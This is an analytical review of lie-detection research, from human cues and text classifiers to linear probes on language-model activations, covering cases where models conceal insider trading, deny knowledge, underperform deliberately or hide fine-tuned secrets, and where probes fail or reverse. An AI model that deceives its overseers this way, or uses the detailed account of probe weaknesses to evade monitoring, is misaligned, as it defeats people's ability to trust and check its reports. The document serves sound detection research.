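A single honest recording of a person is a useful baseline only if people differ from each other more than each person varies from one recording to the next. When they don't, averaging several honest recordings removes most of the harm done by using a baseline, but the gain is still negligible.

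The baseline also has to come from a comparable situation. An innocent suspect may chat calmly about the journey to the police station and then become tense when asked about a theft. Anyone who treats a change from baseline as a sign of lying would suspect this person too.

In the earlier motion-capture study, participants answered a baseline question before the one they could lie about. Those who went on to lie were already moving less during the baseline question. They may have been anticipating the lie, in which case the baseline did not measure their normal movement. Another possibility, suggested by van der Zee and colleagues, is that people who move little were more likely to choose to lie. Stillness would then help identify people who are more likely to lie, but would not show which of their statements were false.

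A baseline of someone's honest behavior also can't show which way that behavior will change when they lie. Li and colleagues cite research in which highly Machiavellian people, who tend to be strategic and feel little guilt, kept more eye contact while lying than other people did. To learn how a particular person lies, an interviewer would need examples of that person's lies, which are rarely available.

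### Training on one collection and testing on another

Computer scientists train classifiers that combine many features of a text. To test whether a classifier has learned something general, they train it on one collection of lies and truths and test it on another. They compare the result with its score on new texts from the original collection, usually by cross-validation. In the common tenfold version, they train on nine-tenths of a collection, test on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every text has been tested.

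In *UNIDECOR*, Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) combined 14 collections of English texts, including hotel reviews, court testimony, opinions and messages from strategy games. No linguistic cue was consistent across them. The word "I" was associated with deception in eight collections, although the researchers had expected it to be associated with truth. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model for analysing text, on each collection and tested it on all the others. For most collections, the model trained on other texts from that collection did best. The models transferred better between similar collections, such as two sets of reviews.

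The scores need care, because they are F1 scores for the deceptive class:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of flagged texts that are lies, and *R* is the share of lies that the classifier flags. F1 depends heavily on how common lies are. If half the texts are lies, a classifier that flags everything has a *P* of 0.5 and an *R* of 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

An F1 score for detecting deceptive reviews is hard to interpret without knowing what flagging every review as deceptive would score. A classifier trained on the Boulder Lies and Truth Corpus and tested on the hotel reviews in Deceptive Opinion Spam had an F1 of 0.66. Half of those hotel reviews are fake, so flagging all of them would have done equally well. A classifier trained on the hotel reviews and tested on the Boulder corpus scored 0.76, but Velutharambath and Klinger give two conflicting counts of the deceptive reviews in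 that corpus. Flagging every review would score 0.46 on one count and 0.82 on the other.

Accuracy can also mislead when most texts are truthful. On two collections of game messages, the model's accuracy was 77% and 95%, but its F1 was zero on both, so it correctly flagged no lies. Truthful texts make up 77% and 95% of these collections, so calling every text truthful would give the same accuracy.

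In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test, using three collections in which lies and truths were about equally common. They trained FLAN-T5, an open language model from Google, on 2,500 opinions, 5,506 accounts of memories and 1,640 descriptions of future plans. The table gives accuracy for the larger of their two versions. The last column gives the effect size for length, calculated from the average word counts. It is positive when lies are longer.

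| Tested on | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Length, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 82.6% | 49.4% | 82.7% | −0.52 |
| Memories | 80.6% | 54.2% | 79.9% | −0.32 |
| Future plans | 71.5% | 55.7% | 72.3% | 0.22 |

We would expect the drop in the third column if cues change direction between collections. False opinions and memories were shorter than true ones, while false plans were longer. Liars' words were more concrete than truth-tellers' in opinions, but less concrete in memories and plans. Liars also referred to themselves less in opinions and more in memories and plans. These last two reversals may help explain why the model did worst on opinions after training on the other two collections.

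Loconte and colleagues' conclusion that the model found no universal rules is too strong. Guessing would very rarely reach 54.2% on 5,506 texts, and that accuracy corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2, which is typical of human cues. The accuracy may also understate how much transferred, because the model used a cut-off suited to its training texts. The results rule out a strong rule that the model could learn from two collections and apply to the third, but not a weak one.

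Training on all three collections restored the accuracy, but that result is not evidence for a shared cue. The model could have classified each text as an opinion, a memory or a plan and applied a separate rule to each type.

Any problem with the labels also affects transfer tests. Researchers studying imagination created the memory collection by having some people recall an event and others invent a story. Loconte and colleagues relabelled the invented stories as deceptive. A classifier trained on this collection may therefore have learned to separate memory from imagination, in which case there is little reason to expect it to work on insincere opinions.

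### A collection with nothing to transfer

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* suggests that much of the earlier success in detecting deception may have come from quirks in how people collected the texts. Its own collections, called DeFaBel, were designed to remove some of these quirks. In the two newer ones, each participant saw ten factual statements, chose the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and explained it. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. This produced 402 pairs of arguments in English and 484 in German.

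Asking participants about their beliefs before they wrote solved a problem with the original German collection, where participants reported their beliefs only afterwards. People who argue against their own view sometimes change that view to match what they wrote, so an argument that began as deceptive could be labelled honest.

Classifiers performed close to chance on these arguments even when they had trained on other arguments from the same collection. Larger language models and more elaborate instructions made little difference. The best F1 scores from prompted models were between 0.53 and 0.57, apart from a score of 0.73 that came from calling everything deceptive. On an older collection of opinions about topics such as abortion and euthanasia, a trained model scored nearly 0.8. The training and test sets covered different topics, so the model could not have reached that score by memorising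 which positions were insincere.

In both collections, people argued for and against their own views, so writing against one's beliefs does not by itself change the wording much. But only the DeFaBel participants expected a bonus for convincing arguments. The true statements in the opinion collection average 67 words and the false ones 51. People may write more about a view they hold when nobody pays them to argue well for the other side, in which case the classifier was partly detecting effort.

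The researchers acknowledge that their task resembles persuasive writing, in which a liar and a debater may use the same words. The participants also had little to lose, and the experimenters had told them which side to argue. The collections therefore show that current methods can't detect some written deception, but they don't show that a false alibi would be equally hard to detect.

### A brain detector that partly tracked selfishness

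Poor transfer suggests that a lie detector has learned something too narrow, but a detector can also transfer too broadly. If it also works on choices that involve no lying, it has probably learned something that merely accompanies lies. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* to test a detector based on functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain.

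In the scanner, 33 people played a game with a partner who couldn't see the payoffs. One option might pay the player $10 and the partner $7, and the other the reverse. The player sent a message, and the partner then chose an option. In the deception game, the message was a true or false claim, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In the control game, it stated a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". A selfish player could steer the partner towards the same payoff in both games, but had to lie only in the deception game.

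Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on brain activity in the deception game. Given a new person's average image for lies and average image for honest messages, it correctly identified the lies for 78.8% of people. They then applied it to the control game, where nobody could lie. It separated selfish from generous choices for 69.7% of people, which was not significantly worse. For single choices, the AUROC was 0.57 in the deception game and 0.55 in the control game. The classifier had relied heavily on something that lying for money and honestly choosing money have in common.

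To remove the shared part, Lee and colleagues measured how activity at each point in the brain varied with selfish choices in the control game. Call this pattern *c* and the classifier's weights *b*. In its simplest form, the correction is:

new *b* = *b* − ((*b·c*) / (*c·c*)) *c*

Suppose the brain has only two points, *b* is (2, 1) and *c* is (1, 1). Then *b·c* is 3 and *c·c* is 2, so the correction subtracts 1.5 from each weight and leaves (0.5, −0.5). The dot product of the new weights and *c* is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the score no longer rises or falls with selfishness in the control game.

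After the correction, the AUROC for single lies was still 0.56, while the correlation with selfish choices in the control game fell from 0.08 to almost zero. The original classifier did no better than chance on the harder test of telling lies from merely selfish choices, and the corrected one reached an AUROC of 0.533. This is significantly above chance but corresponds to a *d* of only about 0.12, close to the median for human behavioural cues.

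Even this small remainder may not be specific to lying. The lies and the selfish choices came from different games with differently worded messages, so the classifier might have responded partly to the wording. Comparison with the control game also cannot remove the effects of guilt about lying, because nobody lied in that game. All the lies were told for money, so the study does not show whether the corrected classifier would detect a lie told to spare someone's feelings.

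The 78.8% figure would be hard to use in practice. It depends on averaging many choices to reduce noise, and the researchers had to know which messages were lies to compute those averages.

Motive can also affect brain activity during lies. Neuroscience News' *Brain Activity Reveals When White Lies Are Selfish* describes an experiment by Kim and Kim in which people lied to earn a reward for themselves, for a stranger or for both. In people with more selfish motives, lies that benefited both people produced activity in part of the prefrontal cortex that resembled the activity during purely selfish lies. A classifier trained on only one of these kinds of lie could therefore learn signs of the motive along with signs of deception.

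### False text and deceptive text

Selfishness is one confound, and falsehood is another. *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024), which introduced the first DeFaBel collection, separates what a writer believes from what is true. Camels store fat in their humps, not water, so an argument about humps can fall into any of four groups:

| Argument | Writer believes it | Writer does not believe it |
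|---|---|---|
| Humps store fat | True and honest | True but deceptive |
| Humps store water | False but honest | False and deceptive |

The DeFaBel researchers later gave Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model, one argument of each kind, and it classified all four as honest. Its explanations mostly cited accuracy, although the researchers had told it that the writer's intention mattered more than the facts. It even described an argument that camel humps store water as accurate.

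False statements are harder to distinguish from deceptive ones when a machine writes the text. A chatbot asked to review a hotel may write that the bed was comfortable, although it has never slept in one. The claim is false, but the chatbot isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. A person who posts the review as their own may well be. A person who invents a hotel stay makes a similar claim, knowing it is false.

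A classifier that separates chatbot reviews from genuine guests' reviews might be detecting machine writing rather than deception, and it could fail on human liars. The same problem can affect studies of human lies. The DeFaBel researchers checked for suspiciously fast answers and unusual formatting to find participants who had used text generators, but acknowledge that they may have missed some. If people use a chatbot more often when arguing for something they don't believe, a classifier could learn the chatbot's style as a cue to lying.

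A fair comparison would set a chatbot's false statements against its own true ones, so that the writer is the same for both. This is impossible for hotel reviews because the chatbot has no real stays to describe. Researchers can make the comparison for facts the chatbot demonstrably knows, and they can examine its activations as well as its words.

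## The evidence for a shared lie direction in language models

Researchers looked for a sign of truth in language models' activations before they looked for a sign of lying. If a model's activations mark "Paris is in France" as true, a reply that they mark as false may be a lie, because the model has the right information and its reply contradicts it.

### True statements, false statements and the word "not"

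In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on the activations that true and false statements produce in a model. Burns and colleagues developed a method that needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation and looks for a direction that consistently separates the two, since exactly one of them is true. Other features can also separate such pairs, so the direction may not represent truth. Marks and Tegmark, who later collected their own simple statements, called this line of work controversial because critics had shown that the probes failed to generalise in basic ways.

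Levinstein and Herrmann found the best-known failure, in which probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", may not work on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain this with two directions. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other separates them with opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements.

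A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mix of the general direction and a second direction that changes sign when a sentence is negated, so its predictions can reverse on negated sentences. A detector built on one motive can similarly reverse under another. Training the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels the second direction and leaves the general one, which works for both.

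Bürger and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and LLaMA-3 8B. They also used the general direction to detect lies that a model produced itself in more realistic scenarios. They report an accuracy of 82% on these lies in their conference abstract, while Bürger reports 95% in an online summary of *Truth is Universal*. In the discussion of that summary, Bürger concedes that the general direction could be a combination of other features, in which case it might fail on unfamiliar text.

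The "universal" in the title refers to several models, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that some models have no consistent truth direction. They also found that more capable models represent truth more strongly, particularly when sentences contain negations.

### Falsehood and the intent to mislead

A direction for the truth of a statement is not the same as a direction for the intent to deceive. Ideal probes for the two would disagree about some of the commonest forms of speech:

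| What someone says | Truth probe | Intent probe |
|---|---|---|
| An honest answer | True | No intent |
| A made-up alibi | False | Intent |
| Mary's accurate remark about Valentino's illness | True | Intent |
| A sentence in a novel | False | No intent |

Either direction could be shared by many lies. A falsehood direction might detect fabrications whatever the liar's motive, but it would miss people who mislead by telling the truth. An intent direction, if models have one, would cover both. Most test collections consist largely of cases from the first two rows, where the probes agree, so a high score on them does not show which direction a researcher has found. Von Klinski and colleagues note that several probes presented as deception detectors are in effect trained to detect lies.

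### From instruction pairs to insider trading

The best-known evidence that one direction covers different lies comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B using instruction pairs with simple scientific facts inserted. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the method comes almost unchanged from earlier work by Zou and colleagues, with "untruthful" replaced by "dishonest" in the instruction.

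They then tested the probe on much more elaborate behaviour, including deliberate underperformance and concealed insider trading. In the trading scenario, described by Smith and colleagues, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it makes the trade anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Nobody tells the model to lie at that point, so this is a harder test than more instructed falsehoods would be.

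*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. A probe trained only on short factual sentences could therefore separate lies about a stock trade from honest statements almost perfectly. This is hard to explain unless the activations in the two situations have something in common, though that need not be lying.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose a cut-off for the probe that was meant to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, and they reported detecting at least 96% of lies with it. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code, which set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens pooled over all the replies, instead of averaging the scores within each reply and then finding the average that 1% of replies exceed. After they corrected this, detection on a set of role-playing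 lies fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected cut-off must be stricter, so the original one flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

The correction does not change the AUROCs, but even without a mistake, a probe with a high AUROC can miss many lies at a low false-alarm rate. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 catches about 98% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.96 catches only about 56%. Real probes can catch fewer than this calculation predicts. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 18.9%, compared with a predicted 71%.

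A low false-alarm rate on Alpaca is also weak evidence that false alarms would be rare on honest text that resembles a lie. A recipe request differs from a tense conversation with a suspicious boss in many ways besides honesty, so an honest trader questioned by the boss might trigger false alarms far more often than someone asking for a recipe.

Cooney and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of lies caught and the percentage of honest replies passed. Guessing would score 50%. The median was 84% on their varied collection of lies, and the probe tended to do better on more capable models. The original success was therefore not limited to one model. But these lies all came from prompts designed to make the model lie, unlike those about insider trading.

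### Instructed and uninstructed lies in the same model

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, directly compared the two ways of obtaining lies in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt described a scenario, stated a relevant fact and asked a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, or to fabricate or omit information. In what Luikham calls the spontaneous version, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive without telling it to, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether the reply was deceptive.

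Luikham first found a direction for each setting by subtraction, then compared the two by their cosine:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u·v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here |*u*| is the length of *u*. The cosine is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Over the replies, the cosine was 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, compared with 0.011 by chance. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the directions are partly aligned but far from identical.

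The overlap is less remarkable than a comparison with random directions in the full activation space suggests. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√8,192, or 0.011. But Ying and colleagues found that activations in the closely related Llama 3.3 70B vary mainly along fewer than 100 dimensions, and random directions within 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1. Luikham's values are still well above 0.1.

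Probes trained in one setting also worked in the other:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed replies | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous replies | Instructed replies | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous replies | Spontaneous replies | 0.981 |
| End of instructed prompts | Spontaneous replies | 0.918 |
| End of spontaneous prompts | End of spontaneous prompts | 0.604 |

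The 0.999 result is less impressive than it looks because Luikham labelled each instructed reply as honest or deceptive according to its instruction. The two groups therefore differ in their prompts as well as in what the model said, and almost any direction related to deception might separate them.

The score of 0.918 is more informative. The last row shows that activations at the end of a spontaneous prompt, before the model replies, barely predict whether it will lie. A probe that detects spontaneous lies must therefore be picking up something that develops during the reply. But the probe that scored 0.918 was trained on activations at the end of instructed prompts, before the model had said anything false. The pattern that an instruction to deceive produces at that point seems to reappear when the model lies without being told to. However, Luikham tried several token positions and this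 combination gave the best result, so the score may be somewhat inflated.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) also tested a detector on uninstructed lies, with much less success. The detector separated prompted lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers caution that the lies it missed were subtle.

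Probes that distinguish types of lie transferred from spontaneous replies to instructed ones, but not the other way. Luikham trained probes to sort replies into fabrications, omissions and honest answers. Probes trained on spontaneous replies correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. Probes trained on instructed replies correctly classified 99.5% of honest answers, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A model told to fabricate may form a representation of the word "fabricate", or of the task it describes, that it doesn't form when it makes something up unprompted.

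Luikham also tested whether the directions affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations, or subtracting them, while it wrote. Adding the instructed fabrication direction to spontaneous prompts raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of fabricated replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest, compared with 35% for random directions.

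This shows that what the model computes in one setting can influence lies in the other, but not that the two settings share a single direction. Luikham took the steering directions from the end of the prompt. At the layer where the probes worked best, the instructed and spontaneous directions at that position were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. If the same is true in the earlier layers used for steering, two nearly perpendicular directions can both make the model lie.

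Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, give another reason not to conclude from a successful probe that a model has only one direction for deception. They found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it from the activations, and repeated the process. The number of directions ranged from 20 in one model with 3 billion parameters to nearly 100 in larger models. Two probes may therefore both work well while relying on different directions.

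### Across model families, formats and languages

A lie direction could also be shared between different models. This is a separate claim from one direction covering every kind of lie, since all models might represent instructed lies in one way and white lies in another. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* reported in 2024 that 20 models from four families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, went through the same three stages of internal processing when induced to lie knowingly.

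Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, asked whether a probe trained on one model could detect lies in another. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, because they have different numbers of dimensions and the same dimension means something different in each model. Nyoma therefore gave every model the same 48 neutral prompts as reference points, and represented each new reply by 48 numbers, each the cosine between the reply's activations and those for one reference prompt. A probe trained on these numbers can run on any of the models.

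Nyoma tested three small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8B). The models lied about 24 facts in two formats, a role-play in which some fact is false and a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false.

| Transfer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| To another model family, same format | 0.933 |
| To another format, same family | 0.873 |
| To another family and another format | 0.821 |
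| From English to Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German | 1.000 |

The change of format is the most useful evidence here, because a probe that had learned only the wording of the role-play probably wouldn't work on the game. But in both formats the model is prompted to play at saying false things, while the honest prompts in the role-play experiments are short, direct questions. A probe could therefore be detecting playfulness or fiction rather than lying.

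The perfect scores across languages have the same weakness. Nyoma obtained them on one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with facts about capital cities. If that model has similar representations of an instruction to play a fiction game in English and in Russian, a probe that detects the instruction would transfer between the languages just as well as one that detects lies. There is some reason to suspect that the probe detects the instruction, because Boxo and colleagues found that probes on models of that size did no better than chance at detecting deceptive arguments. The tasks differ, but it would be surprising if a signal of deception were perfect in one and absent in the other.

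The lying prompts were also longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to match. Scores across languages stayed at 1.000, and transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed high, at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, in one case falling from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma found that the filler itself had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3's activations and treats the result as unresolved. The original transfer may have depended on prompt length, or the padding may have disrupted a probe that worked.

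Nyoma also proposes a sign of lying that needs no trained probe. Residual rank measures how much of the activity across a text is left over after its eight strongest patterns:

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest *σ*) / (sum of all *σ*)

In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer for every fact tested. Nyoma attributes this to competing information in the activations when a model encodes the truth but outputs something else.

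Length is a serious alternative explanation here too. A text of eight tokens has at most eight patterns, so its residual rank is zero, and adding varied text tends to raise the rank. Nyoma's length-matched test still identified the lie in 20 out of 20 pairs, but the padding was the word "Note:" repeated. Repetition adds far fewer new patterns than a role-play instruction of the same length. Padding honest prompts with varied, unrelated sentences would be a better control.

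Unlike Luikham, Nyoma could not make a model lie by adding the direction to its activations. In eight attempts on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model never gave a plausible false answer. It became uncertain or incoherent, for example calling the planet Mercury "Harmony". Subtracting the direction when the model was lying never made it answer truthfully. A small model may be unable to turn the direction into a coherent lie, but one would also expect these results if the probe had found a direction for fiction.

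### Lying or following an instruction to lie

Most of these positive results depend on instructions to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on such instructions, which also produced all of Nyoma's natural-language lies and half of Luikham's data. A probe could succeed in many of these tests by detecting that someone has asked the model to deceive.

Jayabahu works out when the two possibilities become indistinguishable. Call *d*ₕ the share of replies in which the model lies after an honest instruction, and *d*ₗ the share in which it lies after a deceptive one. (Neither is an effect size.) With equal numbers of both instructions, the label "told to deceive" matches the label "lied" in this share of cases:

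½ [(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₗ]

Each response can be labelled by whether the model was told to lie or by whether it did lie. If the model lies after 5% of honest instructions and 75% of deceptive ones, and the two kinds of instruction are equally common, the labels agree in ½ (0.95 + 0.75), or 85%, of cases. If the model always obeys, the labels always agree, and more data of this kind can't show which one the probe has learned.

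Jayabahu therefore looked at cases where the labels differ. In one control, the inserted replies stated no answer, so none could be a lie, but probes still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions. In another, every prompt contained a deceptive instruction, and the model sometimes lied and sometimes told the truth. Only two wordings of the instruction produced enough replies of both kinds. The AUROCs for ranking lies above truths were 0.607, slightly better than chance, and 0.080, which means the probe usually scored truths as more deceptive than lies. These are small tests in an artificial game about a secret number, but they show that a probe can detect a deceptive instruction without detecting whether the reply is a lie.

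von Klinski and colleagues found a similar problem in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model the part of a flat-earther, a medieval physician or another character with false beliefs. The instruction-pair probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.862 when the false answers followed a character prompt and the true ones followed an ordinary assistant prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, it fell to 0.438. Most of its apparent success must have come from the difference between the prompts.

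However, obedience alone cannot explain the scores. In the test where the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually scored the obedient wrong answer as more honest. A probe that treated obedience as a sign of lying would usually have scored that answer as less honest. Probes trained on plain true and false statements, with no instructions to lie, made the same error. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest links dishonesty with breaking rules.

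The probe can also fail when a model is told to conceal something. Cooney and colleagues instructed a model to deny knowing the user's gender, and their version of the Apollo probe had chance-level balanced accuracy and an AUROC of 0.68. On models trained to hide something, with no instruction in the prompt, balanced accuracy was 52% but the AUROC was 0.75. The probe therefore still picked up some of the signal from instructed lies, but its cut-off was poorly suited to these models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained on many kinds of falsehood and then did much better at detecting denials of hidden goals. They also detected political falsehoods.

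The best evidence for a shared signal that is not just a response to instructions comes from von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They trained it on simple facts, but added questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. They inserted both the right and the wrong answer after that prompt and labelled each by whether it was correct, so following the instruction no longer coincided with telling the truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.980 on the characters' false answers when the prompts differed and 0.976 when they were the same. Its AUROC was also above 0.9 on two Gemma models.

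That direction tracks whether a short answer contradicts what the default assistant would say. Many plain falsehoods probably share it, including ones that the character sincerely believes, so it is not evidence of a direction for deceptive intent. Mary's answer about Valentino would probably score as honest.

These experiments also compare ways of getting models to lie more than motives for lying. Luikham's spontaneous scenarios each contained an incentive to lie, but the reported AUROC covers all the scenarios together. A probe could reach 0.918 overall even if it detected nearly every lie told to protect a company but far fewer of those told to spare a customer's feelings. To check for such a difference, researchers would have to keep the probe fixed and score the lies for each motive separately against honest replies to the same prompts.

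## Why a probe can score lies as more honest than truths

Liars' Bench allows something close to this comparison. Kieron Kretschmar and three colleagues released it in 2025 to let researchers run one fixed detector on several kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain replies from the tested models, all open-weight: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 3 27B. In five datasets a prompt leads the model to lie, and in the other two the lies come from models that Kretschmar's team fine-tuned to lie.

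The table gives AUROCs for Llama probes trained on instruction pairs. The benchmark uses layer 20 of the model's 80, while Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe with the same method at layer 40. The table omits Soft Trigger, a dataset in which a fine-tuned model answers falsely when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase.

| Dataset | The lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claims to be human, for example | 1.00 | 0.97 |
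| Instructed deception | States a false fact that the prompt encourages | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Conceals the use of inside information | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gender Secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |

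In the harm-pressure knowledge report, the model sees a multiple-choice question on a subject such as biological weapons and has to say only whether it knows the answer. At layer 20 a lie gets a higher score than an honest reply in only 12 of 100 pairs.

An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the probe responds to a systematic difference between these lies and the honest replies, but with the wrong sign. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.88 here and lower it to 0 on the convincing game. Knowing which scores to reverse would require labelled lies.

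### How wording can produce the reversal

Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. This is why merely checking for a denial, as mentioned earlier, gives such a high AUROC. Counting ties as half, it is:

½ × (1 + 125/139 − 135/2000) = ½ × (1 + 0.899 − 0.068) = 0.916

A detector that scores denials as more deceptive than other replies has an AUROC of 0.916, so one that scores them as less deceptive has an AUROC of 1 − 0.916, or 0.084. A probe that only treated "I do not know" as a sign of honesty would therefore score slightly below the real probe's 0.12. This doesn't prove that the real probe follows the wording, but it means we don't need to assume that the model represents these lies as the opposite of other lies.

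Better evidence comes from persona directions, a method that Mahadik and Skapars introduced on smaller Llama models. They had a model play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker and a whistleblower. The direction is the average activations of the deceptive roles minus those of the honest roles, so finding it requires no labelled lies. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt it for Llama 3.3 70B, where at layer 20 it also scored the false denials as more honest than truths, with an AUROC of 0.148.

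The eight deceptive roles all lie by controlling what they disclose. Al Zami and colleagues therefore added ten roles: four that know something but claim not to (such as a feigned novice), three that are honestly ignorant, and three that know something and say so. The direction built from all 25 roles scored 0.882 on the false denials at layer 20 and 0.912 at layer 40.

This apparent repair came mostly from the direction learning the wording of a denial. A direction built from only the ten new roles, with a cut-off that flags 1% of ordinary replies, flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer.

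They later expanded the role-play from 30 questions to 150, and the AUROC of the 25-role direction on the false denials fell by 0.134. Most of the fall came from questions that an honest role answers with "I don't know". These examples of honest ignorance made denials score as more honest, as we would expect if the direction follows wording.

### Identical sentences and random directions

To hold the wording fixed, Al Zami and colleagues scored only the 190 replies that consist of the same one-sentence denial. On these, the persona direction from all 25 roles had an AUROC of 0.721 at layer 40. The middle 95% of 1,000 random directions reached up to 0.733, so the persona direction was no better than the best random ones.

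The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, because the model knows the answers in one group and not in the other. If the two groups also differ in topic or difficulty, the activations will reflect this, and a random direction will often pick up part of the difference. This could explain how a random direction can score 0.733.

On the full dataset, random directions do even better, with the middle 95% of their AUROCs reaching 0.926 at layer 40. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so this range also extends down to about 0.07, and more than one random direction in forty would score below 0.12. A very low AUROC on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model represents false denials as the reverse of other lies. The layer-40 probe's 0.936 is also less impressive than it looks, because it is barely above the top of that range.

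### A direction for what the model knows

A denial of knowledge is a lie only if the model knows the answer, so Al Zami and colleagues looked for a direction that tracks knowledge. They took 60 general questions that Llama can answer and 60 questions that nobody can answer because they ask about private, unrecorded details of real places. After every question they inserted the same two denials, such as "I do not know the answer." They subtracted the average activations after the unanswerable questions from those after the answerable ones. Since the replies are the same in both sets, their wording cannot affect the result.

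Research by Galeone and colleagues, cited by Luikham, gives some independent reason to expect such a direction. They found that the direction for recognising a subject was perpendicular to the one for refusing to answer questions about it. A model might therefore represent what it knows separately from what it is willing to say.

The next table compares lies with honest denials worded the same way, at each model's middle layer. For Gemma, the replies share only their opening sentence.

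| Model | Lies, honest denials | Instruction-pair probe | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78, 112 | 0.779 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494, 729 | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435, 128 | 0.543 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34, 85 | 0.481 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beats the random range clearly on Mistral and Llama and narrowly on Qwen. It does not beat that range on Gemma, though 34 lies are too few to be conclusive. On Llama the ordinary instruction-pair probe does about as well, so at the middle layer that probe too picks up something other than the wording of the reply.

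The probe may not be detecting knowledge. The answerable and unanswerable questions differ so much in form and topic that a text classifier can tell them apart 95% of the time. Questions that nobody could answer also differ from the ones Llama honestly fails, which have answers it doesn't know.

Results on the instructed-deception dataset add to the doubt. The model should know the answer there whether it lies or is honest, so a measure of knowledge alone could not separate lies from honest replies. But the direction scores 0.906 on Llama's replies and 0.277 on Gemma's. It must also be tracking something else, which is related to lying in opposite ways in the two models.

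Gender Secret provides another test because its lies and honest replies are both denials. On the fine-tuned Llama, a knowledge direction built inside that model scored 0.861, above the random range's maximum of 0.824. In a control using the original Llama, which has no secret, that model's own knowledge direction scored only 0.629 on the same conversations, so the text alone does not explain the result. On Mistral's version of Gender Secret, however, the knowledge direction scored 0.440.

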